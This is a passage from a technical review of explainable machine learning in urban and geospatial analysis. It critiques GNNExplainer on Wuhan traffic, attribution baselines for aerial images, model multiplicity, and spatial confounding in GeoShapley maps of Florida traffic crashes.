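Liu and colleagues' main example is a section of Jiefang Avenue, one of Wuhan's busiest roads. The section has 15 connections, and the network correctly put it in class 4. The five features with the highest scores were bus, truck, car, building and road. Liu and colleagues link these to earlier findings that traffic is heavier on wide roads, among dense buildings and near public transport. Among the connections, the links to four roads had the highest scores. These roads run through a mix of land uses, and the two that contributed most cross residential areas.

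Buses, trucks and cars in a street photograph are themselves traffic, so the network has reasonably learned that roads with many vehicles in their pictures also carry many taxis. Street-view images are therefore useful for estimating traffic where nobody has counted it, but the vehicles in them do little to explain why the avenue is busy. Buildings and road width explain more, though they ranked fourth and fifth.

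GNNExplainer gives each feature one mask for the whole neighbourhood of a road, so a high score for buses could come from buses on the connecting streets rather than on the avenue itself.

*Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) notes that the scores also have no sign, so they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. A high score for buildings could mean that the model predicts heavy traffic where there are many buildings, or where there are few. For the road and sky features, Liu and colleagues have separate evidence of direction, since both shares correlate with taxi volume across the city.

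### Averages for each class of traffic

To describe the whole city, Liu and colleagues averaged the feature scores over all roads with the same predicted class. They also looked up the land use around the important connected roads:

| Predicted traffic | Five highest feature scores | Most common land uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (least) | Pedestrians 0.73, cyclists 0.71, wall 0.69, pole 0.61, bike 0.60 | Residential, educational, sport and cultural |
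| 1 | Building 0.79, fence 0.71, pedestrians 0.65, tree 0.63, wall 0.58 | Residential, medical, administrative |
| 2 | Grass 0.75, motorcycle 0.71, car 0.66, light 0.63, sidewalk 0.56 | Residential, park and green space, commercial |
| 3 | Car 0.72, fence 0.69, tree 0.68, cyclist 0.63, bus 0.59 | Residential, unclassified, educational |
| 4 (most) | Bus 0.77, car 0.70, road 0.70, building 0.68, sky 0.60 | Residential, commercial, industrial |

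Residential land ranks first in every class. Liu and colleagues attribute this mostly to its covering the largest part of Wuhan. They are surely right, because it would probably rank first even in a random choice of connected roads.

Comparing the important links with all links would correct for this. Suppose 50 percent of all links lead to residential roads and 8 percent lead to industrial roads, but among the important links in class 4 the shares are 45 and 15 percent. Residential roads would then be slightly under-represented among the important links, and industrial roads would appear almost twice as often as expected.

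Land use was not an input to the network. The authors laid the land-use map over the results afterwards, so the last column only describes where the important roads lie. They attribute light traffic near schools, hospitals and government offices to traffic controls, but educational land also appears in class 3, the second busiest. The "unclassified" entry in that class consists mostly of bridges and tunnels that the land-use map does not cover.

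The averages hide variation between roads too. A feature that scores 0.9 on half of the roads in a class and 0.5 on the rest has the same average as one that scores 0.7 on all of them. Grouping by predicted class also mixes in roads that the network misclassified. Common versions of the software start every mask near 0.5, so a score of 0.56 for sidewalks may reflect little more than the starting value.

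### More residents for Zhuyehai

The scores for population raise similar problems. Liu and colleagues write that roads with many cars matter more to the estimate in sparsely populated areas, but the average score for cars was 0.71 in the lowest population class and 0.75 in the second highest. Cars were among the top five features in every class except the highest.

The authors then used the results to plan changes to Zhuyehai, the neighbourhood in their example with the lowest population level. They raised the shares of buses, buildings, pedestrians, sidewalks and walls in its pictures by 20 percent and cut those of road, sky, cars, trucks and lights by 10 percent. They also added roads connecting its trunk roads to others and gave the new roads the average features of the existing ones. The network predicted a significantly larger population, and GNNExplainer ranked the new roads as the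 largest contributors.

This experiment shows how the network responds to an edited record, not whether more people would move to Zhuyehai. The difference is clearest for pedestrians, who are in the pictures partly because people already live nearby. The importance scores also did not determine whether to raise or lower each feature. Liu and colleagues justify raising the first group of features by saying that these objects appear more often in populated areas, but the table of scores they cite doesn't show how often anything appears.

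The edited record may also be impossible. If road, sky, cars, trucks and lights fill 60 percent of the pictures and the first group fills 12 percent, the edits remove 6 percentage points and add only 2.4, so the shares total 96.4 percent instead of 100. Liu and colleagues call the example "naive" and oversimplified compared with real planning. They also acknowledge that their changes ignore the spatial dependence among features and roads.

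### GNNExplainer in benchmark tests

An explanation can also misdescribe the network. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) treats an explanation as faithful only if it is both sufficient and necessary, and combines the two scores with a harmonic mean. An explanation that scores 0.9 for sufficiency and 0.1 for necessity gets only 0.18, so a high score on one can't easily make up for a low score on the other.

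Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested eight explainers on two kinds of two-layer network, including the kind used in Wuhan. They changed features or removed links in the order each explainer ranked them, and also in random order. Their score, pertinence, is the share of steps at which the explainer's order damaged the prediction more than the random order did. A random ranking should score about 0.5.

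| Explainer | Features, predicting classes | Links, predicting classes | Features, predicting numbers | Links, predicting numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The table's columns are for predictions about nodes. Input × Gradient, the simplest method in the table, multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with that input. Integrated Gradients averages this rate along a path from a baseline to the actual input.

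These results suggest that the list of features for Jiefang Avenue in Wuhan is more reliable than the list of connected roads. GNNExplainer ranked features well when the network predicted classes, but its ranking of links was barely better than chance. Ties count against the explainer in this test, so its score of 0.54 may be slightly too low. The test also rewards finding inputs whose removal hurts the prediction, while GNNExplainer looks for inputs that are enough to preserve it. Removal is still the relevant test for a planner who wants to know which connected road matters most. The test included no road networks, so it would be worth repeating the comparison in Wuhan, especially as Input × Gradient takes only about a hundredth of a second per prediction.

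GNNExplainer also gives slightly different results each time because it starts from random masks. Nerini and colleagues recommend running it several times before relying on the scores. The average class 4 scores for road and building differ by only 0.015, so their order on a single road could easily change between runs.

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) tests explainers on molecules for which the correct explanations are known. If a label depends on whether a molecule contains a boron atom, for example, a good explainer should highlight that atom. The benchmark has 50,000 molecules and seven tasks, and the best network was nearly perfect on most of the tasks. GNNExplainer's average AUROC for ranking relevant atoms above the others was 0.67, where chance is 0.5. Five gradient-based methods scored between 0.81 and 0.87.

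GNNExplainer did better on molecules that lacked the pattern, where no atom should have stood out. It singled out none in 68 percent of cases, and only one of the five gradient methods did better. This matters for quiet streets, which may have few taxis simply because nothing brings them there. A list of a street's five most important features would still present five features as important.

These molecules are small graphs with one label each, so the test is closer to Wuhan's population task than to its traffic task. Researchers could run a similar test on the street network. They would invent a rule for traffic, such as one that depends only on buses on connected roads, train a graph neural network on the traffic values the rule produces, and check whether the explainer finds the rule.

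### How much accuracy is enough

Even a perfect explainer would be describing networks that make mistakes. The traffic network was right for 77.5 percent of test roads on average over ten runs, and Liu and colleagues explained the best run, which reached 78.9 percent. The population network was right for 59.2 percent of neighbourhoods. They consider both networks good enough to interpret, and argue that the explainer's scores can provide insight into urban phenomena "as long as the predictive model is robust".

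The accuracy of 77.5 percent is hard to judge because Liu and colleagues report neither the share of roads in each class nor the accuracy of a simpler model. If the five classes were equally common, guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. But the class limits were set with Jenks natural breaks, which groups similar values and can produce classes of very different sizes. Most cities have many quiet roads and few busy ones. If 70 percent of Wuhan's roads were in the lowest class, always predicting that class would be right 70 percent of the time, and the network's accuracy would be much less impressive. A similar comparison showed that the network for US household moves barely beat always predicting "no move".

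The same network without links would be a useful simpler model for comparison. If it predicted traffic just as well, the scores for connected roads would describe a part of the model that hardly affects its accuracy, like the coordinates in Hull. Another good comparison would be a model that uses only the vehicles in the pictures.

A model doesn't have to reach a particular accuracy to be worth explaining, because explaining a poor model is a good way to find out why it fails. But conclusions about Wuhan require at least that the network beats these simpler models and that its errors aren't concentrated in the places under discussion.

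Liu, Song and Yi (2026), in *R Codes for Degree of spatial interpretability*, provide a way to check for patterns in the errors. (This is a different Liu.) Their code calculates Moran's I for the outcomes in a test set and for the model's errors, and does the same with the q statistic from the Boston study. It turns each pair into a score, $\eta_a$ for Moran's I and $\eta_h$ for q, and combines them into three measures:

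$$\theta_{\min} = \min(\eta_a, \eta_h), \quad \theta_{\text{probable}} = \max(\eta_a, \eta_h), \quad \theta_{\max} = 1 - (1-\eta_a)(1-\eta_h)$$

If each score is the proportional drop in a statistic from the outcomes to the model's errors, a model that cuts Moran's I from 0.5 to 0.1 scores 0.8 on that statistic, and one that also cuts q from 0.4 to 0.2 scores 0.5 on q. The three measures are then 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.

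Despite the name, the calculation does not involve an explanation, so a network that nobody can interpret would score well if its errors had no spatial pattern. The measure is more useful as a check before interpretation, because overall accuracy can hide clustered errors, as Liu, Song and colleagues argue in the companion paper, *Degree of geocomplexity for diagnosing spatial pattern loss beyond prediction accuracy*. In Wuhan, a map of the wrongly classified roads would serve the same purpose.

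### Test roads next to training roads

The accuracy figures also depend on how the authors chose the test roads. They picked 20 percent of the roads at random for training and 10 percent for validation, and tested the network on the remaining 70 percent. A test road that meets four others, each of which meets three more, has 16 roads within two steps. The chance that at least one of them is a training road is $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or 97 percent.

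The network averages the pictures of neighbouring roads, but it never receives their traffic classes as inputs. Connected roads therefore have similar averages, and they also tend to have similar traffic, since most taxis continue from one to the next. A network can do well on such a test by recognising the look of a district where it was trained on the traffic classes of other roads. This helps fill gaps between measured roads, but it may be useless in a district with no measurements.

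Spatial block cross-validation is a harder test than random folds. The analyst divides the map into contiguous regions, then withholds each region in turn and trains on the others. *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) compares the two methods on models that predict the share of census forms that households did not return. A regression with autocorrelated errors had a typical error of 3.9 percentage points with random folds and 5.0 with blocks. A version that also included neighbours' features did slightly better than this regression with random folds but slightly worse with blocks.

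Researchers must also make choices about the blocks, such as their size and shape, which Stock examined in a 2025 study of mapping from satellite and field data. Roads on either side of a block border still touch. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), on image classification, describes the usual remedy, which is to discard data in a buffer along the border, and points out that researchers set the buffer's width as a distance instead of matching it to the area that the model uses. A two-layer graph network uses some of the same pictures for a test road and a training road if they are up to four steps apart. A complete buffer would have to keep them at least five steps apart, which could remove much of a well-connected street network.

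Blocks can also be too pessimistic. If the withheld region contains the only university district or the only port, the network has to predict conditions it has never seen. In *Navigating challenges in spatial machine learning* (2026), Nowosad, Bonannella and colleagues recommend matching validation to the intended use. By that standard, a random split is reasonable for estimating traffic on scattered unmeasured roads in Wuhan. Withholding whole districts is a better test of the general claim that wide roads and open views go with heavy traffic, because a general relationship should also hold in those districts.

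The choice between random folds and blocks can distort an explanation even when predictions remain good. *Flexible nonlinear spatial autoregressive models under spatial confounding* (2026) simulates data with a known $\rho$, the strength of neighbours' influence in the spatial lag model from the Chicago section. The fitted model also contains a smooth surface over the map, which can absorb part of that influence. Cross-validation set the number of fitting rounds, and more rounds made the surface more flexible. With random folds, the median was about 290 rounds, and the false-positive rate of tests on $\rho$ roughly doubled. With blocks, the median was between 130 and 168 rounds, the bias in $\rho$ stayed below 0.012 and the false-positive rate was between 5.6 and 8 percent. Random folds led to a more flexible surface because it helped to predict places whose neighbours were in the training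 data, whether or not the model correctly separated the neighbours' influence from the surface's effect.

In Wuhan, the same problem could affect how the network weighs a road's surroundings against its own features. One check would be to train the network several times, leaving out a different district each time, and explain its predictions for that district. If buses and road width still had the highest scores for busy roads in every withheld district, the result would be much less likely to depend on neighbouring roads in the training set.

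## Aerial images, gridded data and equally accurate models that disagree

The explanations for Wuhan's streets used words such as "bus" and "sky" because the model's inputs were shares of named objects. Most networks that classify aerial images work directly on the pixels. In *Integrating XAI and GeoAI*, Xing and Sieber (2021) applied SHAP to one of these, the widely used 16-layer VGG16. They used the UC Merced dataset, which has 100 images for each of 21 land uses, and the network labelled 89.1 percent correctly.

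They examined two images closely, a runway that the network classified correctly and an overpass that it misclassified as a mobile-home park. In the network's second layer, SHAP highlighted patches of the runway image that supported "runway" and counted against "river", but it found nothing of predictive value in the overpass image. In the ninth layer, SHAP gave no visible explanation for the runway, while the patches it highlighted in the overpass image suggested that greenery next to cement had caused the error.

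Two images can't show how common such problems are. Xing and Sieber use the images to illustrate broader objections: a neutral baseline is hard to find, highlighted patches have no geographic meaning, smoothing blurs the boundaries between land uses, and cutting images into tiles discards context.

### Black rectangles and other baselines

When SHAP explains an image model, it fills the parts of the image treated as absent with background data. Xing and Sieber want background data that count neither for nor against any class, and they attribute the empty result in the overpass's second layer to the background data they chose.

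Explanation methods that hide patches of an image and record how the model's score changes can mislead when they fill the patches with black. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) describes a network that gave an aerial image a score of 0.90 for farmland. The score rose to 0.99 when a black rectangle covered part of the farmland, so such a method would count that part as evidence against the farmland label. Black patches, which set pixel values to zero, are also a problem in satellite images with a thermal band, where zero has no physical meaning.

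*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared black, noise, blurring and other baselines on ordinary photographs. None both removed the information and left a realistic image. The choice of baseline also changed which attribution method seemed most faithful, and the paper proves that this happens even with linear models. Suppose a model calculates $5x_1 + x_2$ from two pixels with values 0.1 and 0.9. Setting each pixel to zero in turn lowers the output by 0.5 and 0.9 respectively, so the second pixel matters more. Adding noise that averages 0.5 to each changes the output by 2.5 and 0.5, so the first matters more.

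Their own baseline is an artificial image for which the features in the network's second-to-last layer are zero, which is close to what Xing and Sieber asked for. It achieved a better compromise than the other baselines. But each network needs its own version, so explanations of two networks would no longer use the same baseline.

Klotz and colleagues recommend the simpler option of filling the gap with the average pixel value, though the gain is modest. They tested a common check on explanations, which removes parts of an image and measures how the prediction changes. Its reliability was 0.61 when the gaps were filled with black and 0.64 when they were filled with the average. Removing the least relevant parts first, instead of the most relevant, raised it to 0.75.

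*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses generative inpainting, in which a model fills a gap with plausible scenery, to study how dynamic elements affect people's impressions of street pictures. Inpainting suits this task because a street still looks like a street without its cars. It is less useful for land use, because filling a hole in a field with more field removes no evidence. Picard and colleagues found that it did not solve the problem for photographs either.

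Land uses that cover much of an image are hard to assess with any baseline. Klotz and colleagues hid windows of 50 by 50 pixels in images as small as 120 by 120, which leaves at least 83 percent of the image visible. If the whole image is farmland, the prediction may hardly change wherever the window goes. Methods that divide a fixed total among the pixels have a related problem. In one image, farmland and urban land had similar scores, but the farmland covered more ground, so its pixels received at most 0.02 each, compared with 0.18 for urban pixels. A reader could easily mistake the farmland for the less important of the two.

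### Names, boundaries and tiles

Later work has partly answered the objection about meaning. *Modeling Subjective Urban Perception with Human Gaze* (2026) describes an earlier study that divided street pictures into named elements and used linear regression to relate them to residents' perceptions. Greenness and enclosure had significant effects, and a planner can understand both. But an explanation of this kind can only include the named elements. If these include "building" but not "derelict building", it can't show that dereliction matters.

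*Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead extracts recurring patterns from an image network and has a language model name each one from the images where it is strongest. The method was developed for general images, and it discards concepts that look like shortcuts, such as descriptions of the background. That makes sense for building a better classifier, but an analyst diagnosing the overpass may need to see a shortcut like "greenery next to cement".

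Good predictions don't show that a model relies on the same things as people. According to *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026), researchers validate street-view models almost entirely by how well they predict human ratings. As its title indicates, models can predict those ratings even though their internal representations of streets have only a limited resemblance to brain activity.

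The objection about boundaries still applies. Xing and Sieber were concerned about SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over noisy copies of an image because raw gradients are erratic in deep networks. Klotz and colleagues recommend GradCAM, which did best overall in their tests, but its maps are coarse too. GradCAM calculates one value for each position in the network's last convolutional layer and enlarges the result. A standard network of the type they used reduces a 120 by 120 pixel image to a 4 by 4 grid in that layer. With pixels 10 metres wide, each value covers about 300 metres, which is too coarse to show where housing ends and fields begin.

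On the European satellite images, 50 percent of GradCAM's highest-scoring pixels lay inside the land use it was explaining, compared with 47 percent for a random map. On sharper images from Asia, the figures were 74 percent for GradCAM and 59 percent for a random map.

Tiling also remains standard. For one of their data sets, Klotz and colleagues used scenes cut into 400 pieces, each 60 metres wide. A runway would cross many of these, and an explanation of one piece can't attribute any of the prediction to the rest of the runway. Xing and Sieber suggest reassembling the pieces by their original coordinates. This restores the context for the reader, but the network still made each prediction without it.

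### Three models of two neighbouring cells

Klotz and colleagues stress that nobody knows the correct explanation of a real aerial image. They cite a review of about 200 remote-sensing studies, only 16 of which assessed their explanations numerically. Equally accurate models can also have different explanations, as the first section discussed, and even a perfect explanation method would not change that.

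The smallest example has two neighbouring cells on a grid. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be their tree cover on some scale, and suppose that the two are nearly equal in every observation. The outcome is ten times their common value. Three models then predict equally well, but their Shapley values differ. For an observation where both cells have the value 3, compared with a reference where both have the value 1, the contributions are:

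| Model | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10x_1$ | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| $10x_2$ | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| $5x_1 + 5x_2$ | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Each row is an exact explanation of its model. The rows apply the same method to different models, whereas the grade example in the Seattle section applied different methods to the same model.

The models disagree only when the cells' values differ. If a city planted trees in cell 1 alone and raised its value from 3 to 4, the first model would predict an increase of 10, the second no change and the third an increase of 5. The city would want to know which prediction is right, but past data contain almost no cases that could show this.

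### 360 networks with a known answer

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, measured how much this matters on a whole map. They started with monthly sea-surface temperatures, expressed as departures from normal, on a coarse grid with 460 ocean cells. From the correlations between cells, they generated artificial maps and gave each map an outcome:

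$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{460} C_i(x_i)$$

Each cell $i$ has its own randomly drawn curve $C_i$, made of straight segments. Because the cells don't interact, the true attribution of cell $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$.

Krell and colleagues then strengthened the correlations in nine steps. Each step mixes the previous correlation matrix $R_{k-1}$ with a matrix $J$ in which every pair of cells has a correlation of 1:

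$$R_k = (1 - w_k)\,R_{k-1} + w_k\,J, \qquad w_k = 0.1,\ 0.2,\ \ldots,\ 0.9$$

By this formula, two cells that are uncorrelated in the real data reach correlations of 0.10, 0.28, 0.50, 0.70, 0.85, 0.94, 0.98, 0.996 and 0.9996.

For each of the nine levels and each of four training set sizes (1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 maps), the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for a total of 360. They explained 100 held-out maps for each network with SHAP and, separately, with Input × Gradient, the simple method that did well in the graph benchmarks. They measured agreement with the truth as the correlation between an explanation and the true attributions across the cells. SHAP's results became stable only at 10,000 model evaluations per map. They also tried LIME but dropped it because its explanations had practically no agreement with the truth.

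They expected average agreement to fall as the correlations increased, but it didn't. With 1,000 training maps it even rose at first, probably because more uniform maps made the prediction task easier. But the agreement scores went from a fairly narrow bell curve at the lowest level to a wide scatter from the sixth level on, with more poor explanations than at the lower levels despite the better average. An analyst who trains and explains a single network gets one of these explanations at random and can't tell whether it is a good one.

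With a million training maps, the networks learned the true function closely, and agreement was almost perfect at every level of correlation.

### Different functions or faulty explanations

The scatter may arise because the networks learned different functions, as the three models of tree cover did, or because SHAP describes a given network inaccurately when its inputs are correlated. Krell and colleagues looked for the second cause in two ways.

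They first tested each explanation against its own network. They set 50 randomly chosen cells to zero, recorded the change in the prediction, and repeated this 30 times. If an explanation is faithful, the prediction should change most when the chosen cells have the largest total attribution. In a second test, they changed one cell at a time. Scores on both tests stayed roughly level as the correlations increased, so the explanations remained about as faithful to their own networks as before.

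Krell and colleagues then calculated SHAP values for square patches of cells in two ways, first treating each patch as a single player and then adding up the values of its individual cells. The results were nearly identical. The researchers reason that the two would differ if correlation were distorting SHAP, and conclude that the scatter mostly reflects what the networks learned.

The conclusion is probably right, but the patch comparison adds little support for it. If a network has learned a sum of separate curves, as in the true rule, the two routes give the same answer however strongly the cells are correlated. The runs with a million training maps are better evidence because they used the same SHAP calculation on equally correlated inputs and recovered the truth. Correlation alone therefore can't make the explanations wrong.

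Explanations agreed substantially better with the truth when calculated for patches of 2 by 2 cells instead of single cells, and the gain tended to be larger where the correlations were stronger. Most of the disagreement between networks was therefore about which of several adjacent cells to credit, as in the table, where every row totals 20. This part of the study used only four of the ten networks because of the computing time.

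Larger patches show less detail. At 8 by 8, the largest size tested, the whole grid has at most 12 patches. The choice of groups can also change the explanation. In an earlier study of FogNet, a network that predicts coastal fog, Krell and colleagues found that explanations at different scales could describe the model in completely opposite ways. Checking several patch sizes before relying on one is therefore worthwhile.

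### From ocean grids to urban data

The experiment didn't use data from a city, but the ambiguity between nearly equal inputs carries over to urban data because it doesn't depend on what the inputs measure. It applies as much to floor area and number of rooms as to the greenness of adjacent blocks. The size of the effect in a city is unknown.

One reason is that the artificial outcomes had no noise, so even a tiny difference between two cells could reveal which one mattered. House prices and crime counts are much noisier. According to the standard error formula in the section on local models, a model with two features and a random error of size 1 needs about 530 observations to get the standard error of a slope down to 0.1 when the features have a correlation of 0.9, 2,500 when it is 0.98 and 125,000 when it is 0.9996. Singapore's 328 subzones would be too few in all three cases.

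The true rule was also unusually simple, because no cell's effect depended on another cell. In a city, a park might cool the next block only if no tall building stands between them. Each input also always referred to the same piece of ocean, whereas the top left pixel shows a different place in each aerial image. Networks for such images combine pixels into edges and shapes, and Krell and colleagues expect explanations of single pixels to be less useful for these networks. Repeating the experiment with urban heat or land-cover grids, realistic noise and interactions between cells would address most of these gaps.

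*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) provides evidence closer to the tables of features common in urban analytics. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. If the first tree happens to split on floor area instead of number of rooms, it removes most of the signal the two share. The remaining signal slightly favours floor area again, so an arbitrary first choice can grow into a large difference in SHAP values.

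Caraker and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 50 features in groups of five. With a correlation of 0.9 within groups, they repeated each procedure 50 times and compared the feature rankings. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.958 for the best single model, 0.938 for one very large model with about 15,000 trees, and 0.977 when they averaged the SHAP values of 30 models trained with different random seeds. The gap between single and averaged models was much wider on a medical data set with many near-duplicate measurements. There, the best single model scored 0.376, while their own averaging method, which deliberately selects models that rely on different features, scored 0.925.

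In a separate experiment at the same correlation, the choice of model accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the importance scores and the choice of data sample for 38 percent. An analyst who resamples the data but keeps the model's settings and random seed fixed could therefore miss much of the uncertainty.

### Explaining many models

The practical remedy is to explain many models and report how much the explanations differ. An analyst trains perhaps 30 models with different random seeds and settings, keeps those whose accuracy on held-out data is close to the best, and explains each with the same background data. The analyst then reports each feature's average contribution at each place and how much that contribution varies across models.

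In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared pools of 100 networks on five data sets. (The "Rashomon effect" is the existence of many equally good models.) The networks often relied on different features even when they gave the same answer. On a standard set of small photographs, at least two networks of similar accuracy chose different labels for up to about half of the test images. Apicella and colleagues similarly advise treating such cases as uncertain. On a map, the analyst could grey out places where the models disagree about whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

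Reporting the spread also makes it harder to choose a convenient explanation. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) points out that an analyst with several near-optimal models can change the explanation, without losing accuracy, by choosing which model to report. It proposes a score based on the feature that the most models rank among their top few. The score is zero if all models agree on that one feature, so it can understate how much they disagree. In a study of house prices, for example, the score would be zero if every model ranked living area near the top, even if the rest of the ranking differed from model to model.

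*Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) averages the effect curves of near-optimal models and adds confidence intervals. The average closely followed the best model's curve on energy efficiency data but clearly diverged from it on forest fire data.

In the ocean experiment, the ten networks' explanations also tended to match the truth on the maps where they agreed with each other. One would expect this if each network's errors were independent. Two explanations that each have a correlation of $r$ with the truth then have a correlation of $r^2$ with each other, or 0.81 if $r$ is 0.9. If all the models share an error, their explanations can agree and still be wrong, so it helps to include different types of model as well as different seeds.

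Averaging makes an explanation more stable, but not necessarily more correct. Averaged over the three models, the contribution of each tree-cover cell is 10, which would be wrong if only cell 1 affects the outcome. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their measure of accuracy, which assumes that correlated features deserve equal credit. It would be safe to report that the two cells together contribute 20, and that the share of each could be anything from 0 to 20.

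## Whether mapped effects on traffic crashes can be read as causes

An unrecorded feature of a city can mislead every model an analyst compares, which matters most when an explanation leads to advice. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Nonlinear Relationships and Spatial Heterogeneity of Influencing Factors*, used GeoShapley to map what drives traffic crashes in Florida, and then recommended changes to its roads. (This is the Li who created GeoShapley.)

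The study used crashes recorded in 2023 and 2024 to calculate the number per square kilometre per year in each census tract. The average across tracts was about 55. The 15 predictors include the density of four classes of road, intersections, traffic volume, speed limits, residents' education and employment, and a score from 0 to 10 for how compact a neighbourhood is.

An automated search over several types of model selected XGBoost, which had an R² of 0.88 and an average error of 12 crashes per square kilometre, compared with 0.81 and 20 for MGWR. The paper reports XGBoost's mean squared error as 2,604 in the text and 1,239 in a table, and only the second fits an R² of 0.88. Even the table's figure implies some very large errors, since its square root is 35, nearly three times the average error.

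The compactness score contributed most to the predictions, followed by intersection density, traffic volume, the density of traffic monitoring sites, and location. Among the top eight features, 36 percent of the total contribution depended on location. That share may be too high, because GeoShapley's regression can assign interactions between non-location features to location.

Predicted crashes rise sharply once compactness exceeds 7 and peak where speed limits average 35 to 45 miles per hour. They fall until the share of graduates reaches about 35 percent, then rise. Several effects differ across Florida. Additional intersections raise the prediction far more in downtown Orlando than in rural tracts, and a larger share of graduates goes with fewer crashes around Miami but more in rural areas.

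Lu and colleagues often describe the mapped effects as effects on crash "risk", but crashes per square kilometre mostly measure how much activity a place has. Suppose that, per square kilometre, a downtown tract has 100 crashes and 50 million kilometres of driving, while a rural tract has 2 crashes and 0.5 million kilometres of driving. The downtown tract has 50 times the crash density, but a driver there is half as likely to crash per kilometre driven.

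### From contributions to recommendations

Lu and colleagues recommend speed humps and raised crossings in compact neighbourhoods, roundabouts at urban intersections with many crashes, and lower speed limits on city corridors. They suggest free child seats and driver education for disadvantaged communities. They write that agencies can use targeted measures to "address the underlying causes of crashes in high-risk zones".

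GeoShapley doesn't estimate what any of these measures would achieve. Lu and colleagues take those estimates from other sources, such as a federal figure that roundabouts reduce crashes by 39 percent. Building a roundabout doesn't change the feature in the model, because a converted intersection still counts as an intersection. They use the map to suggest where to build, which assumes that roundabouts help most where the model attributes the most crashes to intersections. The study doesn't test this. The Wuhan planning example made a similar assumption when it used a model's response to plan a neighbourhood.

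The monitoring sites show why the assumption is risky. The model predicts more crashes in tracts with more monitoring sites, which Lu and colleagues explain by noting that agencies concentrate monitors in dense urban areas. They don't propose removing monitors to reduce crashes. But intersections are also concentrated in dense urban areas, and the attribution scores don't distinguish features that cause crashes from features that accompany them.

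The effects of residents' characteristics are even harder to interpret. The study counts crashes where they happen, but the census describes the people who live there, and many of the drivers may live elsewhere. The pattern around Miami is therefore weak evidence for Lu and colleagues' suggestion that higher education goes with safer driving.

Tian (2026), in *Nonlinear and spatiotemporal dynamics of land finance and urban expansion in China*, also bases policy recommendations on attributions. Chinese local governments raise money by selling land-use rights. Tian used XGBoost and GeoShapley to relate this revenue to the growth of built-up areas in 204 cities since 2002, with data for 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020. The contribution of land revenue was positive in 12.75 percent of cities in 2005 and in 67.65 percent in 2020. Tian concludes that land revenue went from restraining expansion to driving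 it, and recommends stricter scrutiny of land supply in fast-expanding cities.

The effect of revenue may not have changed, because contributions can change sign while the slope stays the same, as in the house-size example. Average land revenue grew about twelvefold over the period, so if the reference data cover all four years, most cities would be below the average in 2005 and many more would be above it in 2020. Tian's curve is consistent with this, since contributions are generally negative when revenue is below 27 (in the study's units) and positive when it is above 105, and the average of the logged revenues corresponds to about 45, between the two. Expansion could also cause higher revenue, because a city that is expanding for other reasons has more land to sell.

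### An unrecorded feature of the streets

Pim, Prates and Carvalho (2026), in *Spatial Confounding*, describe the underlying problem with a simple model of the outcome at place $s$:

$$Y(s) = \beta_0 + \beta_X X(s) + Z(s) + \varepsilon(s)$$

Here $X$ is a recorded predictor, $\beta_X$ is its true effect, and $Z$ is the influence of an unrecorded feature that varies over space. If $X$ and $Z$ are related, leaving out $Z$ biases the estimate of $\beta_X$. This bias is called spatial confounding.

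Imagine two districts where every intersection causes two crashes a year. Poor sightlines, which nobody has recorded, cause additional crashes. District A was built all at once, so its sightlines are equally poor throughout. In district B, the older streets have both more intersections and worse sightlines. All numbers are per square kilometre:

| District | Intersections | Crashes from intersections | Crashes from sightlines | All crashes |
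|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| A | 6 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| A | 8 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| B | 8 | 16 | 12 | 28 |

The analyst sees only the district, the intersection density and the total number of crashes. In district A, each extra intersection per square kilometre is associated with two more crashes, which is the true effect. In district B, it is associated with five more, because sightlines add three. If the city closed two intersections per square kilometre in B and left the sightlines alone, it would expect ten fewer crashes based on the map, but there would be only four fewer.

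A model that fits these data perfectly has the same fault. The last tract in the table differs from the average by 10. GeoShapley would attribute 7 of that difference to intersections and 3 to their interaction with location, but intersections actually account for 4 and sightlines for 6.

If the sightlines had instead been worse by the same amount throughout B, they would have appeared as a location effect. If poor sightlines had coincided with intersections in both districts, the slope would be 5 everywhere, so a uniform map can be confounded too. MGWR would produce the same errors, so the broad agreement that Lu and colleagues report between their GeoShapley and MGWR maps, and present as validation, doesn't rule out confounding.

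Including coordinates sometimes helps, because they can stand in for a hidden feature that changes slowly across the map, as long as the predictor varies over shorter distances. *A Latent Factor Panel Approach to Spatiotemporal Causal Inference* (2025) describes this as a common premise of methods that adjust for spatial confounding. That premise fails in district B, where intersections and sightlines change together from tract to tract. Pim and colleagues also warn that when a predictor varies smoothly, a flexible spatial term can capture some of the same signal. This can shrink the predictor's coefficient, make it less certain or reverse its sign.

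### Comparing each place with itself

A more convincing solution is to observe the same places repeatedly. In *Spatial Context as a Time-Invariant Confounder* (2026), Zhipeng Li and Stewart Fotheringham developed a version of MGWR that does this. Earlier work, including *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Fotheringham and Ziqi Li, 2023), distinguished a place's direct influence on the outcome from its influence on the slopes. The 2026 paper adds that places also shape the predictors, as when wealthy regions invest more in public transport.

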